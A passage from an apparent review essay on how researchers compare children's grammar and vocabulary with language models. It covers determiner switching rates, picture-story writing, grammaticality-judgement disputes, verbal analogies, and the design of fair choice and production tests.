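Other researchers have reached different conclusions about when children learn the rule. Meylan et al., in *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category*, analyzed an unusually dense set of recordings of one child and found that productivity, the ability to form combinations one hasn't heard, was low at first and increased later. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that such analyses depend on knowing what the child has heard, while recordings capture only a tiny fraction of it. They also object that Meylan et al.'s statistical model gave no stable answer for most of the children. Alhama et al. (2024), in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun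 combinations*, avoided the first problem by using a computer model whose input they knew completely. The model produced its first new combinations at a similar point to 64 children.

Researchers can measure the same thing in text that a model writes freely. *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies the overlap measure to such text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that models paired some nouns with a determiner those nouns never appeared with in the training data, such as "a" with "keratin".

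### Switching from "a" to "the"

Using "the" and "a" well means putting them with the right kind of word and choosing between them based on what the listener already knows. Vázquez Martínez and Yang measure this choice with the switching rate. When one speaker uses a noun with "the" or "a" and the other then uses the same noun, the switching rate is the share of cases in which the second speaker changes the determiner.

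In one recording, a mother asks about "the dog" and the child answers that "the dog" won't stand up properly. Switching to "a dog" would sound odd, because they are talking about the same dog. In another, a mother asks whether the child has ever had "an itch", and the child correctly switches to "the" when pointing out "the itch over there". One of these two exchanges contains a switch, so the switch rate is 0.5. The rate is 0.215 in conversations between adults, and the 12 children averaged 0.226 when talking to their mothers.

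Vázquez Martínez and Yang then tested 45 language models on the children's conversations. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a" with a noun, they gave each model the conversation so far and the child's sentence, and compared the probabilities of "the" and "a" in that position. If the mother had said "an itch" and the model gave "the" a probability of 0.7, they added 0.7 of a switch to the model's total.

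| Speaker or model | Training text | Agrees with children | Switching rate | Overlap test | Switching test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | – | – | 0.226 | Pass | Pass |
| LTG-BERT (BNC) | 100 million words | 86.6% | 0.225 | Pass | Pass |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 85.3% | 0.239 | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-BERT (causal) | 100 million words | 89.8% | 0.247 | Pass | Fail |
| LTG-BERT (small) | 10 million words | 64.0% | 0.433 | Pass | Fail |

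Thirty models passed the overlap test, although four of them did so by choosing "a" almost every time. Only LTG-BERT (BNC) and RoBERTa-base passed both tests. The children had heard perhaps 10 to 20 million words, and no model trained on that little text passed both. The small LTG-BERT's switching rate was close to 0.5, the rate expected from random choices.

GPT-BERT agreed with the children most often but failed the switching test. Vázquez Martínez and Yang cite this as evidence that accuracy on a two-way choice doesn't show adult-like knowledge. But a model passes if its average over the 12 children simply doesn't differ significantly from the adult rate. Given how much the rates varied between children, any average between about 0.18 and 0.25 would pass. GPT-BERT narrowly failed at 0.247 (p = 0.041), and RoBERTa-base passed at 0.239. With about 20 children and the same variation, RoBERTa-base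 would have failed too. The much higher rates of the models trained on 10 million words are stronger evidence that something is missing.

A high switching rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores the conversation, either. Children repeat the other speaker's determiner in about 77 of 100 exchanges. If a model made the opposite choice in a random tenth of the exchanges, it would switch in about eight where the child repeated and repeat in only two where the child switched. Its switching rate would then be 28 per cent, compared with the children's 23. A model could also pass by repeating the mother's determiner at random 78.5 per cent of the time. It would have exactly the adult rate but would agree with the child in only about two-thirds of the exchanges.

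GPT-BERT's high agreement may also come partly from memorization, because its training text included these recordings. The two models that passed both tests had not been trained on them.

Although the speech is natural, the model still makes a two-way choice. The child decided to speak, thought of the noun and built the sentence, and could have said "my dog" or "that dog" instead. The model receives the finished sentence with one gap and is marked correct if it gives "the" a higher probability than "a", even if it gives "my" a higher probability than both. Researchers score minimal pairs in the same way, but here the sentence follows a real conversation. This is a clear improvement on testing isolated sentences, because both options are grammatical and only the context can decide between them, but it doesn't show that a model could take the child's part in the conversation.

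### The case for natural speech and what it leaves out

Vázquez Martínez and Yang have other reasons for preferring natural speech besides young children's unreliable judgements about sentences. Researchers have dated most milestones in children's grammar from recordings of their speech, and can compare a model with that record. Tests can also understate what children know. By their account, children form plurals by the age of two but don't reliably pass the wug test until they start school. Finally, language is for speaking, and a conversation shows whether a child uses "the" and "a" at the right moments.

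But recordings miss knowledge that children don't express. Overlap and switching count only the nouns that a child uses with "the" or "a", so a two-year-old's "want ball" contributes nothing to either measure, although the 90 per cent criterion would count the missing word as an error. This matters because children start by leaving out determiners, as La Fiandra, Fernandez and colleagues report in *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*.

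A child who leaves out "the" may still know something about it. Vázquez Martínez and Yang themselves cite research showing that infants recognise determiners as a category and use them to work out which words are nouns. Recordings of infants' speech could not have shown this. They also cite a comprehension result from a 1976 study, in which three-year-olds interpreted "the" and "a" in context with 85 per cent accuracy. The gap between understanding and speech also appears outside English. *Lexical development of noun and predicate comprehension and production in isiZulu* reports that children aged about two to three understood both nouns and predicates better than they produced them.

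What children say also depends on the situation. Children talking to their mothers about toys in front of them can often safely say "the", because both can see which toy is meant. *Reference production in Mandarin–English bilingual preschoolers* looks at how children introduce someone or something new, which is harder. When doing this in English, the preschoolers used a phrase with "the" 62.5 per cent of the time, and their mothers only 26 per cent. Mandarin has no equivalent of "the", so children who speak only English might do better. Still, a child whose switching rate is close to an adult's may not use determiners like an adult in other situations.

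Some comparisons use children's speech but don't have the model generate text. For *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from the homes of 20 English-speaking families. Parents reported which words their children said, and the researchers estimated the age at which half of the children would say each word. The models' probabilities for the words were correlated with these ages. This suggests that the same features of adults' speech make a word easier for both children and models to learn, although the children had to say the words and the models only had to predict them.

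### Children and models write about the same pictures

*Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (Woloszyn and Gagl, 2025) compared texts that children and models wrote without answer options to choose from. The children were 251 German pupils, aged 9.6 on average, who wrote about eight picture stories. Each story had six wordless pictures and featured a boy, a girl and a dog. GPT-4V received the same pictures with the prompt "You are a 9.6-year-old child. How would you describe this picture?" A year later, GPT-4o received a similar prompt with two examples of children's texts about other stories. Each of the three collections contained 1,922 texts.

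| | Children | GPT-4V, no examples | GPT-4o, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 111 | 189 | 83 |
| Median words per sentence | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Different words in all texts | 6,364 | 3,855 | 2,354 |

The examples seem to have brought sentence length close to the children's, though the change of model may also have contributed. Vocabulary still differed widely. The children used more distinct words than GPT-4V, even though GPT-4V wrote much more text. Nouns made up 30 per cent of the children's words and 24 per cent of GPT-4o's. Woloszyn and Gagl also measured how closely pairs of words were related within each collection, based on the other words each appeared with. The children's pattern correlated at only 0.2 with GPT-4o's and 0.1 with GPT-4V's.

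This comparison doesn't show that the models have smaller vocabularies than nine-year-olds, because the children's collection has 251 authors, each with their own favourite words, while each of the other collections comes from a single model answering much the same request repeatedly. A fairer comparison would count the different words in each text, or compare the model with one child who wrote 1,922 texts. The models were also writing in the role of a child, and may have used simple words for that reason.

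The instructions differed as well. The children learned the characters' names, discussed the pictures with one another for ten minutes and then had half an hour to write. GPT-4V was given only the pictures and one question, and was asked to describe a picture. This may be why the models often began with phrases like "In the picture I see", while the children told a story. The children could call the girl Lea, so they wrote "girl" only 106 times, while GPT-4o wrote it 1,240 times.

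A model's usual style may therefore account for much of the difference. Bunzeck and Padovani tested this for conversations by training a small version of Qwen3 on transcripts of children talking with adults and having it write 250 conversations. Fragments made up 39 per cent of its utterances and complex sentences 9 per cent. These figures are close to those for real conversations with young children and far from those for most of GPT-4's dialogues. The results are early, and Bunzeck and Padovani have not yet tested whether the conversations make sense or suit the child's age.

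## What counts as a fair match between a child's test and a model's

The German pupils discussed their pictures for ten minutes before writing, while the models got a single prompt. To treat children and models alike, a researcher can give both the same procedure or try to make the test's demands, other than the ability it measures, equally hard for both, but these two aims can conflict.

In a pointing test, a child might see pictures of a dog and a shoe and hear "Point to the dog". A researcher can copy this test for a model by labelling the pictures A and B and asking which one shows the dog. The options and the chance level stay the same, but answering by letter adds demands that pointing does not. The researcher can avoid those demands by comparing the model's scores for how well each picture matches the word. But then the procedures differ, and the model may have the easier task, because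 the child still has to pay attention and resist pointing to the shoe if they like it more.

Task demands have no unit of measurement, so nobody can show that a child's test and a model's make exactly equal demands. But very easy questions in the same format can show whether the format itself is an obstacle, as the mirror-image task did for Wang and colleagues' small model.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a step that is trivial for people may not be for a model. For example, models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb and colleagues attributed this to the need to count positions in the alphabet, which models did unreliably without tools. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so the same written puzzle may be more demanding for the model.

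### Adjusting the test to the test-taker

Infants' behavior can hide what they know, a problem developmental psychologists have long faced. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that when a machine fails a test, researchers should likewise consider whether the test kept it from showing a competence it has. Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons fairer: limit machines as people are limited, limit people as machines are limited, or give people and machines different tasks that suit them.

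Some image classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". A person would probably describe the same pattern as bars on a swirling background, but the classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who chose from a few labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", agreed with the classifiers more often than chance predicts. Part of the original difference between people and classifiers therefore came from comparing people's open generation with a machine's forced choice. But this doesn't mean that people see a crossword puzzle in the pattern, because a short list can also create agreement between test-takers who would describe the picture very differently.

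Firestone illustrates the third approach with studies of reward, which use water or cocaine for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults. Giving rats money would keep the procedure the same, but it wouldn't reward them. Researchers can use the same argument to defend comparing a model's probabilities with a child's pointing. The danger is that they can choose whichever procedure gives the result they hope for. We know from other evidence that children like stickers, and researchers who use probabilities should likewise have evidence that these reflect the ability they are testing.

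Some differences remain after such adjustments. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks could evidently handle the drawings and a two-way answer, so the format does not explain their failure. That makes the failure much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score alone.

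### Practice with nested sentences

In "The dogs that the boy beside the gates feeds are hungry", the verb "feeds" must agree with "boy", although "gates" is closer. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that people scored above chance on this kind of embedded long-range agreement, while a neural network scored below chance. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found the same weakness in newer networks, which were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together but scored below chance when three words were added between them.

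Millière and Rathkopf describe a later study by Lampinen, who pointed out that the people in this line of research had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

The examples probably showed the models what kind of answer was wanted. It seems unlikely that a few examples taught them a rule of grammar that a huge amount of text had not. Still, one could object that the examples taught the models the answer, as Dittmar and colleagues objected about the practice trials that toddlers had before the "gorping" test. The safest practice items use simple sentences that show how the task works without using the construction being tested, and both children and models should get them.

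### Four scores for the same models

The dispute over grammaticality prompts shows how the two kinds of matching can produce different results. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right 56 to 59 per cent of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers were "yes". Eighty people answered the same question and did far better on the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked human-like language abilities.

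The people had pressed C for correct or N for incorrect, whereas the models could reply in any form. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the test and told the models to answer C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older of the two GPT-3 models, and two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people. But both GPT-3 models were still close to chance. They did well only when Hu and colleagues stopped asking questions and instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to paired sentences that differed in the relevant grammatical feature.

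Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to a second one. They argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off they found classified only about 60 per cent of the sentences correctly.

| Test | Older GPT-3 model | Newer GPT-3 model |
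|---|---|---|
| Free reply to the question | 59% | 56% |
| Reply with C or N | Near chance | Near chance |
| Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Near ceiling on most constructions | Near ceiling on most constructions |
| Best cut-off for single sentences | 60% | 58% |

The poor result with a cut-off is weak evidence against the models, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. Suppose a model prefers the grammatical sentence in all ten pairs, but the pairs differ so much in length that no pair's range of probabilities overlaps another's. A cut-off can then separate the two sentences in at most one pair. In each of the other nine, both sentences fall on the same side, so exactly one is classified correctly. The best possible score is therefore 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent.

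Leivada and colleagues' stronger objection is that Hu and colleagues have no human scores for the paired test. Hu and colleagues found that people accepted a sentence more often when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its partner (correlations of about 0.7). The models' pattern across sentences is therefore human-like, but comparing accuracy would require asking people which sentence is better in each of the same pairs.

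Leivada and colleagues also object that Hu and colleagues counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct choice of C. A marker who accepts this reply should also give credit to a child who talks about something else and then touches the right picture.

The standard for a correct answer matters too. In Dentella and colleagues' data, 43 per cent of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had classed as ungrammatical. On sentences with one clause nested inside another, people were right only 47 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded 14 people who failed simple attention checks, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what attentive people know, but it raises the human average. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea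 of human competence.

### Whether people can reread

A similar dispute concerns how well models understand short statements. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested seven models and 400 people. In one item, the text says that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no. People got 90 per cent right and outscored all seven models.

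Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the items to 120 other people. Those who saw the statements and question together, as in the original study, got 85.2 per cent right. Those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared got 73.0 per cent right. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 76 per cent for Falcon and 81 per cent for GPT-4. Both models therefore scored higher than the people who couldn't reread the statements and lower than those who could.

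Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference between their 85 per cent and the original 90 to two very easy check questions included in the earlier figure. But these made up only 5 per cent of the trials, so removing them would lower the original figure only to about 89.5 per cent. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as a different group of participants.

They prefer to compare the model with people who can't reread, because people normally hear or read a sentence once, and searching a text for an answer is closer to solving a puzzle. This is a good reason if the aim is to measure everyday comprehension. But the model can use the whole text when it answers, so people who can't reread face an extra memory demand. Children usually hear the sentence, so a researcher could reduce this demand by repeating the sentence when a child asks.

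Models can also be short of processing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can take a variable number of internal steps before it answers. When it had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big, it preferred "jars" with few steps and the correct "glow sticks" with more. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore report how much processing the model could do, just as they would report how long the children had.

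Marking the models' free replies was also difficult. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants check 840 of them, and treated an original mark as mistaken only if at least 80 per cent of those who judged the reply disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong. Correcting these marks would raise the models' overall score by 16 percentage points. People in the original study had given only one-word answers, so there were no free replies from people to compare with the models'.

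### When the options give the answer away

Many of these changes raised the models' scores by making the test less demanding. An easier format may supply part of the answer instead of revealing what the model knows. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this concern in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* They compared eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on verbal analogies from an online learning game.

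In "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to...", the answer is "chicken coop", but a young child may answer "egg" because they associate eggs with chickens. The game offered five options, so guessing would get 20 per cent right on average. Johnson and colleagues then removed the first pair, leaving only the equivalent of "chicken belongs to...". With no analogy to solve, the models still got between 28 and 62 per cent right.

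| Model | Full analogy | First pair removed | Full analogy, items missed without the first pair | 12-year-olds on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 55% |

Only the three strongest models solved more than half of the items without the first pair. Guessing accounts for much of the weakest performance, as correcting for it lowers XLM-V's score from 28 to 10 per cent. Adults solved 57 per cent without the first pair, so the problem lies partly in the items. Someone who sees "chicken" and five options can often guess which relation is intended.

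Solving an item without the first pair also doesn't show that the model makes no use of the pair when it is there. Claude got 80 per cent right on the items it had missed without the pair, almost twice the 12-year-olds' score on the same items, so the pair must have helped. The full score of 86 per cent therefore overstates how much analogical reasoning the test requires, but it would be wrong to conclude that Claude succeeded only by association.

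The models also made different mistakes from the children, even though misleading associations made the items harder for children and for every model except Claude. A model can therefore get about the same total score as children while solving the problems in a different way.

### Checking what the options contribute

The score without the information that the answer should depend on is a better baseline than the score expected from even guessing, and it can replace the chance level in the correction for guessing. With a chance level of 20 per cent, the ordinary correction gives Claude 0.83. Claude scores 86 per cent with the first pair and 60 per cent without it, so the new baseline gives (0.86 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.65. This estimates how often Claude succeeds because of the first pair when it would otherwise fail, assuming that the pair never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

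The same control works for a child's picture test. Suppose four-year-olds asked only "Which one?" choose the dog 40 per cent of the time because they like dogs. If 70 per cent choose it on hearing "dog", the corrected figure is 0.50, whereas assuming a chance level of 25 per cent would give 0.60. A few children may find "Which one?" confusing without a noun, so it is best to ask it at the end.

Swapping the options, as looking-while-listening studies and Hu and Frank do, controls for other preferences. Averaging the results for the two orders gives a model that always answers "1" a score of 50 per cent. Under a stricter rule, which gives credit only if the model is right in both orders, it would get zero, while a model that guesses independently each time would get 25 per cent.

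Matching the distractors to the answer is difficult because matching one property doesn't ensure that the options are equally attractive. In the analogy game, all five options were associated with the third word, such as "chicken", but adults could still guess more than half of the answers without seeing the first pair. A researcher therefore still needs to check whether the answers can be guessed without the relevant information.

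### The same items by choice and by production

A study could combine these controls by testing children and a vision-language model on the same items in both formats. Suppose it tests 60 four-year-olds and one model on 48 events, such as a horse pushing a cow. Each event has a second drawing with the roles reversed.

In the choice test, the child hears "The horse is pushing the cow" and touches one of two pictures. The model gets the same pictures and the written sentence, and replies A or B. The researchers also record the model's scores for how well each picture matches the sentence, if available, to see how much having to answer with a letter affects the result. In the production test, the child sees one picture, hears an adult say the words "horse", "cow" and "pushing" in a random order, and then says what is happening. The model gets the same picture and the same words in writing. Any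 sentence that gives the animals the right roles counts as correct, including a passive, and the markers don't know whether a child or the model produced it.

Supplying the words keeps a child from failing for lack of vocabulary. It also gives the production test a chance level of about 50 per cent, the same as the forced-choice test, because someone who ignores the roles gets them right half the time. Each child gets 24 events in each format and no event twice, and the researchers swap the two sets for half of the children. The model gets every event in both formats, in separate sessions so that one answer can't influence another.

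There are three checks. Some choice trials leave out the sentence. Others have an easy distractor, such as a shoe beside a horse, to check that the test-taker can use the format. Easy production trials ask for a description of one animal sleeping. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Choice | Production | Choice without the sentence | Easy trials, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
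| Children | 80% | 70% | 50% | 98% |
| Model | 90% | 60% | 50% | 98% |

After correction for guessing, the children score 0.60 on choice and 0.40 on production, and the model scores 0.80 and 0.20. The choice test alone would rank the model higher and the production test alone would rank the children higher, so the full results support neither ranking. They suggest that the model can use word order to choose a picture but often fails to use it when describing one, and that its demand gap is larger than the children's.

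However, with 48 events, the model's gap of 0.60 has a wide 95 per cent margin of error, roughly ±0.33. The model is effectively one participant, so the number of events is the main limit on generalising its result. Running the same events a thousand times would measure how consistently the model answers, but not how it would do on other events.

Other patterns would justify different conclusions:

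| Pattern for a child or model | What one could conclude |
|---|---|
| High in both formats, with chance scores when the sentence is missing | It can understand and express the roles in these events |
| High on choice, low on production, easy trials passed | It knows enough to reject the reversed picture, but can't reliably express the roles |
| High on choice even without the sentence | The pictures give the answer away, so the choice score is not evidence of comprehension |
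| Low on choice, high on production, easy trials passed | Comparing the pictures may be difficult, or the descriptions may follow a habit such as naming the pusher first |
| Low in both formats, easy trials passed | It probably lacks the knowledge that these events require |
| Low in both formats, easy trials failed | The format may be the problem, so nothing follows about grammar |

A child and a model may show the same pattern for different reasons. A child might score low on production because of shyness that the sleeping-animal trials were too short to reveal, while a model might score low because it tends to start with the animal on the left. The researchers can check for this tendency by looking at whether errors depend on the animals' positions.

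Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, used part of this approach with garden-path sentences, which readers at first misinterpret. For example, "While Tom washed the dog slept" at first seems to mean that Tom washed the dog. They tested models with comprehension questions, paraphrasing and picture generation. All three gave similar results, so it is less likely that the questions alone caused the models' errors. But people answered only the comprehension questions, so the study can't show whether changing the format affects people and models in the same way.

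### What a perfect score hides

This design works only if neither the children nor the model gets nearly everything right. If a model scores 99 per cent on choice and 98 per cent on production, its demand gap is almost zero, but production may still be harder for it than choice when the events are less familiar. Scores this high also can't show whether the same sentences are hard for the model and for children.

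*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compares people and models on seven difficult constructions. People did worse on the difficult sentences than on simpler versions, and so did many models. The difference disappeared in models that were too weak, which did badly on both kinds of sentence, and in models that were too strong, which did well on both. GPT-5 got 93.7 per cent right on constructions other than garden paths, but only 46.8 per cent on garden paths, so a model can be too strong for one comparison and suitable for another.

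Probabilities can show differences between test items even when a model gets every item right. In Rakshit and colleagues' study, Llama-2-70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. But it was less certain about actions that people often return, such as kissing and hugging, and people also made more errors on these.

Researchers can also use harder sentences, but young children may then score at chance. They can instead choose a weaker model, or an earlier version of a strong one, whose total score is close to the children's. Because they chose the model for its total score, only the pattern across items and formats can count as evidence of similarity.
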